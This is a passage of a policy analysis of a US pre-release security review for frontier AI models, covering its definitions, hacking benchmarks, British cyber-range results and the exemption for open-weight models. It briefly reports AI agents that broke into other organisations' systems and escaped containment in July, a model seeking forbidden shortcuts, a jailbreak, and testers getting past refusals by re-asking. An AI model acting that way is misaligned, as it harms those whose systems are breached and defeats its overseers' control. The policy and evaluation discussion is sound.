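| Covered models | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk | Axios; Ramkumar in similar words |
| Open-weight models | Exempt; nothing in the framework restricts them once they are released | Axios; Ramkumar and Dahlkamp and colleagues on the exemption |
| Storage | High-security environments | Axios |
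| Access during the 30 days | Detailed logs of who uses a model; limits on employees' access | Axios |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Axios |
| Stage of development | As close to public release as possible | Axios |
| Trusted partners | No known list or criteria | Axios |

The accounts agree on the main points, though the same people may have spoken to more than one outlet. The best-supported terms are the focus on leading closed models and the exemption for open-weight ones. Axios is the only source for the security rules.

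### Which models the framework covers

Axios's sources said the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Ramkumar's sources said the relevant capabilities are in cybersecurity and hacking, and that performance benchmarks show whether a model has them. But they too expected developers and the White House to disagree about which models qualify. In a later Axios story, one source said the government was in effect telling companies they would recognise a new frontier model when they were making one: "you know what I mean".

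"State of the art" usually describes a model's position relative to its rivals. The order instead calls for a threshold on a classified benchmark, with the NSA's director deciding which models pass it. A fixed threshold would cover every model that can do a certain amount of damage, including dangerous models that a comparison would miss because they trail the leaders. No report explains how the two standards fit together. Perhaps companies are meant to use the framework's wording to decide when to come forward, and the benchmark then determines whether a model is covered. In that case the vague wording would do less harm, because a company in doubt could ask.

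The following week, a White House official gave WIRED a more concrete standard, according to *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a summary of the WIRED story by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The official equated "frontier" ability with the level of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The official was discussing when open-weight models might come under the framework, so the standard may not apply to closed ones. WIRED also heard that other parts of the government were pressing the White House for a fuller arrangement with the leading developers because the framework was too vague.

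The phrase "national security risk" probably refers only to cybersecurity and hacking, because Ramkumar's sources mentioned no other risks and the order's benchmark measures no others. But a broader meaning is possible, which could include risks such as help with biological weapons.

Ramkumar and Dahlkamp and colleagues also describe the framework as applying to American developers, a limit that does not appear in the order. The limit may matter little in practice, because, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains, the framework depends on companies wanting to be on good terms with the US government. The article quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, advanced open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

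Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might not have to submit their models. Nobody has reported that the framework lists companies by name. Meta disclosed that same week that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, so a model can evidently cause this kind of trouble without being among the very best.

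Some critics worry more about who applies the definition than about the definition itself. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time and resources, as Liu concedes, and the review lasts only 30 days. Several government offices are reportedly involved, but this only partly answers the objection because the director still makes the decision.

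### Security during the 30 days

High-security storage and detailed logs would help prevent the theft of a submitted model and make any theft easier to trace. But Axios doesn't say whether developers would hand over a model's weights or let officials use the model on the developer's own machines. If the weights stay with the developer, a leak from a government computer could expose test results but not the model.

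It is also unclear whose employees would have limited access. The sentence in Axios most naturally refers to government staff, because the order calls for protection against insider risk. Limiting the developer's staff would be much more demanding, because engineers who are still fixing a model shortly before release need to use it, and the company might have to stop using it for its own work for up to a month.

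No source has described the framework's terms on intellectual property or disclosure, or said whether the NSA may use a submitted model in its own operations. Axios' story on China mentions "agreed-upon security terms", which may mean that officials negotiate some of the protections separately with each developer.

### Why officials want near-final models

Officials asked companies for models close to public release instead of early versions. A late version better shows what customers will get, because training can add abilities until near the end. The British AI Security Institute has tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version succeeded six times in ten, up from three in ten for the earlier one. The newer version also completed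 Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no previous model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, though, chance alone would put the newer version at least this far ahead on The Last Ones almost one time in five if the two versions were equally capable. The newer version also did better on Cooling Tower, but that result also comes from ten attempts. Anyone setting a threshold would need more attempts to tell whether a model had really passed it.

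Late testing leaves less time to act on the results. A developer may be able to add a filter quickly, as Anthropic did with its new classifier in June, but retraining the model could take longer. The request is also hard to meet under the order, which counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners. A company that gives its partners a model six weeks before the public release would have to submit a version that is still some way from final.

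### Trusted partners and foreign governments

Nobody has reported which organisations would count as trusted partners or how officials would choose them. Liu suggests that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital group or grid operator could then check whether it was eligible, and a company that officials turned down could cite the criteria to contest the decision.

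It is also unclear whether a foreign government could be a partner. Axios asked the European Union, which declined to comment, and the United Kingdom, which did not answer several requests. Early access would give allies a chance to repair their own systems, but the developer would have another copy of its model, or another set of people using it, outside American control.

Since then, Britain has had early access to at least one leading model. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its safety report on the model on November 17. No report indicates whether the institute counted as a trusted partner under the framework or got the model under a separate arrangement.

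### How testers measure hacking ability

The benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't know which tests the agencies use. Published tests give an idea of the choices the agencies face.

The simplest tests are short challenges, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and the score is the share that the model solves. Irregular, the company that ran Anthropic's test environment, tested GPT-6 Astra in this way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these average success rates:

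| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Once a model scores 100%, the challenges can't measure how much better the next one is. An overall average would also hide how little the newer model improved at evasion, which matters because an intruder who sets off alarms half the time poses a different problem for a bank than one who sets off none.

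Short challenges are also unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring, according to Ghanem's *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), a talk on the British institute's methods. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several kinds of computer and some defensive tools. On a range, a model has to plan, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. Testers can also count the steps it completes, so they can measure its progress even when it doesn't finish.

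A low success rate on a range can be misleading. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real company, though, the first failure might alert the security team and thwart later attempts. The rate is therefore more informative when the range has defenders who react.

Cost shows who could afford to use the ability. If one attempt costs $100 and a third of attempts succeed, a success costs about $300 on average. A price of several million dollars would restrict the method mostly to governments and large criminal groups, while almost anyone with access to the model could afford a few hundred. Costs also tend to fall, so a model that is too expensive to worry about in one test may become a concern later.

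The amount of human help a model needs also matters. A model that works alone from a one-sentence goal could give a beginner an expert's abilities, while one that needs frequent hints from a specialist mainly makes specialists faster. Measuring that speedup requires a different experiment, in which people attempt the same tasks with and without the model.

Testing a model with the developer's safeguards off shows what it could do if someone removed them or stole the weights. Testing it with safeguards on shows what a customer could get from it, and the difference can be large. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people try to trick the model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The government's dispute with Anthropic in June was about safeguards, but the order calls for the agencies to measure capabilities, so a model that scored as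 dangerous would presumably be covered even if its safeguards were excellent.

OpenAI has published its own threshold. Under its safety policy, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack against hardened targets from start to finish. Outsiders can read and debate this definition, which they can't do with the NSA's, but it depends on words such as "many" and "hardened" that leave room for judgment.

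### The British results of December 2026

On December 1, the AI Security Institute published the results of a much harder test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the first use of Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route deliberately left for models to find.

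The American security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. The network has common business protections, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors its computers for suspicious activity. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models were told to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, but not how to do it.

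| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, the figure that many headlines used. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence but don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty.

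Both Astra models did original research during the test. They formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its earlier ranges. It thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", particularly the condition about new attacks on hardened targets.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report, stresses that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. The range was also easier than a real company's network in several ways. No security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A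 configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, though no passwords or other login credentials. The next version of the range will separately test attacks from outside and attacks from an existing foothold.

The lack of defenders and the head start are the most important of these. They mean the test shows only that the models can take over a hardened network once they have some access to it and nobody is there to stop them, not that they could break in from outside or stay hidden. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer possible ways in but also less to search.

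Other features of the test may understate what the models can do. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled person's guidance could improve the models' performance. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

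Irregular had concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The British institute then found that the model took over, on every attempt, a network that the institute describes as hardened. Both findings can be correct, since Irregular may use "fully hardened" for stronger defences than Zero Energy had. But if the classified threshold used the same word, two competent testers could disagree about whether the same model had crossed it.

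The results also suggest that a benchmark of this kind won't stay difficult for long. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer than it did, but two models completed it on their first attempt. American agencies had only 60 days to develop their benchmark. They could have reused existing tests, but keeping the benchmark difficult would take continuous work. The institute has tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so the results can't yet be used to compare developers.

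### Sorting three models

Suppose three American companies each plan to release a model in December 2026. One model is closed and has the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra. The other two, one closed and one open-weight, match GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the strongest models available in July.

| | Leading closed model | Weaker closed model | Strong open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed? | Yes | Yes | No |
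| State of the art? | Yes | By July's standard, not December's | By July's standard, not December's |
| National security risk? | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Covered? | Yes | Unclear | No |

The leading model meets every part of the definition on any reasonable reading. The order focuses on capability, so the developer would have a weak argument if it claimed that good safeguards remove the risk.

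It is harder to tell whether the framework covers the weaker closed model. In June, officials thought GPT-5.6 risky enough to have OpenAI limit it to about 20 companies, and in August a White House official was still using it as an example of frontier ability. If GPT-5.6 remains the standard, the model is covered. But if "state of the art" means the best current models, it is well behind, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over a network that its successors always took over. The model would be just as useful to a criminal either way. Its developer would have to ask the government whether it is covered, and might not want to if asking could delay the release.

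Under the reported definition, an open-weight model is outside the framework even if its hacking ability is the same as a closed model's. Before release, nobody outside the company can download either kind, so officials would have to classify a model by what its developer plans to do. A company could also sell access to a model as a closed service first and publish the weights months later, and no source has explained how the framework would treat the model in the meantime. The reported clause protecting open models applies "once they've been released", so it doesn't settle how they would be treated before then.

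The order's instruction to assess "AI models" has no exception for open weights, so the NSA could conceivably designate an open-weight model that its developer has no way to submit under the framework. Mitchell reported after the meeting that officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open-weight models, which would remove this mismatch.

### Would the review have caught the July breaches?

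A review shortly before release comes after the developer's own tests, so the framework would probably not have prevented the July breaches. The order lets developers ask about models "under development", which could include an early research model like OpenAI's prototype. But officials gave companies less reason to submit an early model by asking for near-final versions.

A review might have helped indirectly. If testers had given GPT-5.6 Sol long tasks with no solution, they might have seen it look for forbidden shortcuts and warned OpenAI to contain related models more tightly. No report of the government's work on GPT-5.6 mentions such a test.

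The reported security rules were probably written to address dangers other than an agent finding its own way onto the internet. Logs of who uses a model help catch a dishonest employee but do little to stop such an agent. High-security storage could help with both problems if it included strict limits on network connections. If the limits on employees' access apply to the developers' staff, they would also reduce risky internal use, but only for submitted models and for up to 30 days.

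OpenAI says it has since added checks at an earlier stage. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists monitoring of everything its models do, including their written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. These checks come closer to the point at which the July agents escaped. No source describes the framework as giving officials a way to verify them.

An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large AI companies, similarly concluded from the press leaks that the framework did not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. Defenders of the framework could fairly reply that a narrow test of hacking ability is easier to start than a broad one.

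### No process for reporting incidents

Axios reported in its later story that the final copy of the framework shown in August also lacked a process for companies to publicly report real-world harm that their models cause before release. The order had not asked for one.

Congress has not passed a law that defines an AI incident or sets out who should investigate one and how long they may take. According to Axios, some states have reporting laws, but these don't cover events like the one at Hugging Face, and the industry has no formal process. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

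The July disclosures show that two of the organisations Claude models broke into learned of it only because Anthropic chose to search its records and tell them. A company less willing to look, or more worried about its reputation, could have left them unaware.

Publishing a detailed account of a break-in immediately may help other attackers while the victim is still repairing its systems, and developers may search their records less thoroughly if every discovery draws press coverage. A company could instead tell the victims and a government agency at once and publish an account after the repairs. Axios's sources discussed only public reporting, so the framework may already include a confidential channel to the government, but no one has described one.

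## The exemption of open-weight models

On August 4, officials told the companies that the government would not test open-weight models for now, although the order does not exempt them. Much of the American technology industry had campaigned for open models in late July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had instead asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models.

### What officials exempted

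Press accounts differ on whose models are exempt. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cites two sources and doesn't distinguish between countries. According to Fung's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (2026), Bloomberg reported that open-weight models from Chinese developers would go untested. Ramkumar wrote about open models made by US companies.

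The three accounts are compatible if the framework covers only closed models from American developers, as Ramkumar's sources said. That would exclude American open-weight models because they are open, and Chinese ones because they are open and their developers are not American. Nobody had expected Moonshot or Alibaba to hand unreleased models to the NSA, so exempting Chinese models is not the concession that headlines about sparing them suggest.

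Reuters' wording is also broader than the government's practice. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, three weeks after Z.ai released the model. The center and Britain's AISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. No report suggests that officials ended this work on August 4. They probably meant only that open-weight models would not go through the framework's review before release.

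The framework also contains a clause that bars interpreting it as a restriction on open models after their release, according to Axios. Like the order's clause on licensing, this clause does not affect the Commerce Department's export powers.

The exemption was provisional. Officials told industry representatives at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the review, Mitchell reported. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarising American coverage, wrote that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

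### The industry letter

In July, press reports suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Fortune (2026) reported that a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded on July 24 with an open letter to policymakers.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open models to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet and many military and scientific systems. It argues that open weights let a small business or university use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. It adds that customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses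 control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that prohibition would be the wrong response, since defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

The State of AI reports that the letter began with 25 signatures. It had 235 by August 2, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Microsoft stopped adding names after more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. The signatories include Meta, Amazon, Palantir, Hugging Face, the security firm CrowdStrike and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

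The final list of signatories includes Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX, although Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), an early Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, lists Google and xAI as absent. OpenAI also signed, though not at the launch. Anthropic is the only leading American developer of closed models that never signed. Apple and Oracle didn't sign either, but not signing doesn't show that a company disagreed.

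Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in what Willison calls his first tweet. A launch-day post, apparently the same one, argued that the world "needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models". Nvidia develops open-weight models and sells the chips that organisations need to run them. No public account shows that Huang asked for the exemption when he met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump the week before, or that those meetings led to it.

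The letter doesn't ask for an exemption either. It warns against "premature restrictions on open models" but doesn't mention the order or its framework. It lists "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" among the things openness makes possible. A company could sign it and still accept a government test before release. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban or other limits on open models, and thinks the worry was reasonable after what happened to Fable 5.

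Cairncross took a similar position at a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas at about the time of the meeting, saying that the government meant to support open-source AI in the United States and that such models had a "tremendous role". According to Guancha, he also wanted the government's approach to stay flexible so that companies would share information. He argued that formal regulation would hurt the industry and be out of date within 48 hours of getting through the process. These remarks explain why he preferred a voluntary scheme, but not why it should exempt open models.

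### The case for the exemption

Nobody can recall published weights, so restricting an open model after release would mainly affect people who obey the rules. That is a good reason for the clause protecting released models, but a weaker reason to skip testing before release, which is the only time the developer can change the model, delay it or give defenders a head start.

A stronger argument for the exemption is that reviewing American open models could help their Chinese competitors. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework is "a pre-release cooperation mechanism", and Chinese laboratories have little reason to cooperate with it. If an American company had to hold back an open model for up to 30 days, its nearest competitor might be a free Chinese model released without that delay. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists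 four Chinese models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. American developers of open models are trying to catch up, and some report trouble raising money because they give their product away.

The government can still test Chinese models, sometimes before anyone can download them, without the developer's help. Kimi K3 was available as a service before Moonshot published its weights, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as still to come. But testers can't count on early access, and they can't get the developer to fix what they find.

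A good example supports the argument about defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating the July break-in, commercial models refused its requests and GLM-5.2 did not. But a review of up to 30 days would only have delayed such a model, so the example counts more against a ban than against testing. The same is true of the letter's point about competition, because a short review of a few very capable models would not affect the cheaper and smaller ones, which most businesses use for everyday tasks.

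Another argument for the exemption depends on open models staying behind closed ones. If closed models reach each level of hacking ability first, the government can test that ability in a closed model, and defenders can use the model to repair their systems before an open model catches up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Officials might then learn little about the danger from testing the open model later, but they would still learn when the preparation time had run out, which a hospital or power company would want to know.

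### Amodei's proposal and the case against

On July 27, three days after the letter, Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. In a statement Anthropic published, he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that they widen access, strengthen competition at least for some uses, and give customers more control.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it trains in secret. He wants to address the danger through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and action against large-scale distillation of American models.

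His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He thinks open weights may add to this risk because developers can hardly monitor their use and can't withdraw them. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead proposed requiring all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports the same three measures.

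He also disputed the letter's claims about safety, arguing that wide access to a capability might help attackers more than defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. This is a serious objection to the letter but a weaker one to the exemption, because the order's benchmark measures only hacking, so the framework would not test closed models for biological risks either.

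Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so critics suspected it of wanting to slow cheaper competitors. Nvidia gains when more organisations run their own models. Amodei's proposal would at least subject Anthropic to the same tests. He wrote that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and mentioned research by AE Studio and Anthropic on making them safer. According to Guancha, Bloomberg described the exemption as a setback for him.

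In mid-August Amodei repeated that the right rules could allow open-weight models while addressing their specific risks, according to Fortune (2026). He also questioned whether open weights spread power as widely as their supporters claim. He argued that they shift it towards whoever has the most chips and computing capacity, because running a large model still takes a lot of hardware.

The exemption also has a logical weakness. A working threshold would already leave out open models that aren't dangerous, so a separate exemption matters only for models capable enough that officials would want to test them. One can defend the exemption as a way to give small developers certainty, especially since the framework reportedly doesn't define its central terms, but a clear threshold would do the same without excluding those models.

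The evidence that safeguards offer little protection in open models is strong. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits and block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI points out that people who run a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards however good they are.

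The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* draws a similar contrast between closed and open-weight models. The Fable 5 jailbreak showed that closed models have weaknesses too, but Anthropic could take Fable offline and add a classifier before restoring it. If Z.ai published a safer GLM, the old copies would still work.

### Who carries the burden

Some critics were more concerned about fairness. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that a framework that covers only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. TechCentral.ie, which quotes him, says the exemption was probably meant to help the United States compete with China.

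Others thought the exemption might do the reverse. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, said the policy could help Chinese open-source companies. Democratic senators made a related argument about the framework's secrecy.

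The advantage is probably modest. A closed developer that waited the full 30 days would lose about a quarter of a four-month lead, or a seventh of a seven-month one. Many developers would lose less, because they could run their own final tests during the wait. Extending the framework to American open models also wouldn't help OpenAI or Anthropic compete with Moonshot, which would still be outside it.

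The administration has other ways to deal with Chinese models. According to Axios, in 2025 it considered an order that would have let American companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department weighed using the Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign organisations, and other officials considered an advisory against using the models. Hoefer described this as a separate fight over access and government purchasing that was still under negotiation. None of these measures would stop a criminal abroad from downloading the weights.

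Amodei acknowledged that his proposal has the same limit. He wrote that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thought this might be possible at least for biological weapons, which also threaten China. Hedlin argues that American leadership in open models would make such an agreement easier, because both governments would then be restricting their own countries' models. If the United States had no open model powerful enough to fall under the rules, China might see the proposal as an attempt to weaken its industry.

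Hedlin would rather have the government pay developers than only regulate them. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories for open models that met specified standards of performance and safety, and would pay only once the models were delivered. The scheme would need tests much like those in the framework, but developers would have a financial reason to ask for them.

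### How far open models trail

Exempting open models is easier to justify if they are well behind the leading models. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August that open models did not yet match the top American models. In July, AISI had measured the gap between open and closed models by matching each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and comparing their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Type of test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
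|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated networks | None; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the simulated networks is outside that range. CAISI's separate tests also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, though its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2.

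The short tasks are better evidence than the simulated networks, because AISI used 70 tasks and only a few networks. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

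The low prices of open-weight models reduce the protection that their lag in capability provides. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could buy about 70 runs with it for the price of one with Opus. Short tasks that both models always solved cost $0.28 each with DeepSeek's model and $12.50 each with Opus 4.5.

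These comparisons did not test whether open models could match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 provides early evidence. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. One test measured how far models got towards working exploits for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels. Kimi K3 also helped with offensive work without refusing.

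Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found the model much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks. Kimi K3 kept track of what it had done and recovered from failed approaches. But it produced no verified solution on Irregular's hardest set of challenges.

So in August the exempted open models were useful to attackers but clearly weaker than the best closed ones. How much the exemption has mattered since then depends on what officials mean by the frontier. If they use a fixed standard, such as the ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open model would reach that level between August and November 2026. An open model would match GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released in June, between late October 2026 and late January 2027. These dates simply add the lag to the date each closed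 model was announced or released, and AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the spring's jump.

If "state of the art" instead means the best models available at the time, open models that stay a few months behind could remain outside the framework indefinitely, however dangerous they became.

### Whether the exemption still stood in December

Nine days after the meeting, the White House was preparing to extend the reviews to open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to a WIRED report relayed in PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). Participation would have remained voluntary. The plan mattered to banks and payment companies because they were choosing between closed models that the government might have reviewed and open ones that it had not.

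There is no known report that the White House carried out the change. On September 24, Hedlin was still asking what the government should do about increasingly capable open models, and wrote that the question had received surprisingly little attention. Two weeks later, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations included open-weight security among his priorities for a new White House task force, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

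The exemption therefore probably still stood in early December 2026. Nobody outside the government and the companies it briefed can be sure, because officials could have changed the unpublished framework without announcing it.

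## The decision to keep the framework secret

On the day of the August meeting, three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with participating companies. The order neither required nor forbade publication. Officials gave no public explanation at the time. The White House declined to comment to Axios and did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons.

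### The benchmark, the framework and the test results

The order itself classifies the benchmarking process. According to Axios, the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified too. Even some of the order's critics accept a secret benchmark.

The order does not classify the framework, and an unnamed White House official seemed to confirm on August 3 that it was unclassified. "Just because things are unclassified", the official told Axios, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official spoke of "things" in general, but the conversation was about the framework, and nobody in the administration is known to have said since then that it is classified. If the framework is unclassified, officials could publish it at any time without having to declassify it first.

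The order makes no provision for publishing test results. CAISI had published some of its own findings before the order, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May.

### The pause in CAISI's reports

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Officials were reportedly concerned that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

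The White House did not deny the report. Its spokesperson, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. On June 26, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's role in testing but argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

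The pause either ended within weeks or never covered Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, and NIST (2026) released the findings on July 17. UK AISI and CAISI also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. Neither report shows whether CAISI may publish what it finds in American models. Most of what the public knows about CAISI's tests of Fable 5, for example, comes from Anthropic.

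Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick on August 13 why officials had blocked CAISI's reports. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although Trump had directed it to study both in his AI Action Plan. CAISI had no permanent director at the time. One director left after four days in April, and his successor resigned in July after three months.

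A government can publish test results without revealing the test. Britain's AI Security Institute has published success rates for Mythos Preview and success rates and costs for OpenAI's Astra models. A bank or a hospital can use those figures to judge how worried to be, but they don't help a developer train a model to pass. Publishing results for an unreleased model is riskier, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to choose which model to steal. Waiting until the model's release would remove most of that risk.

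### The reasons for secrecy

Mitchell reported two arguments for keeping the framework private but did not say who had made them. One was national security, and the other was that the document was still evolving.

National security is a good reason to withhold parts of the document. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful model would show foreign spies where to look for it, and details of how the government stores the model could help a thief. But officials could remove both and publish the rest. An adversary would gain little from knowing which office a developer should call or how long the government has to reply.

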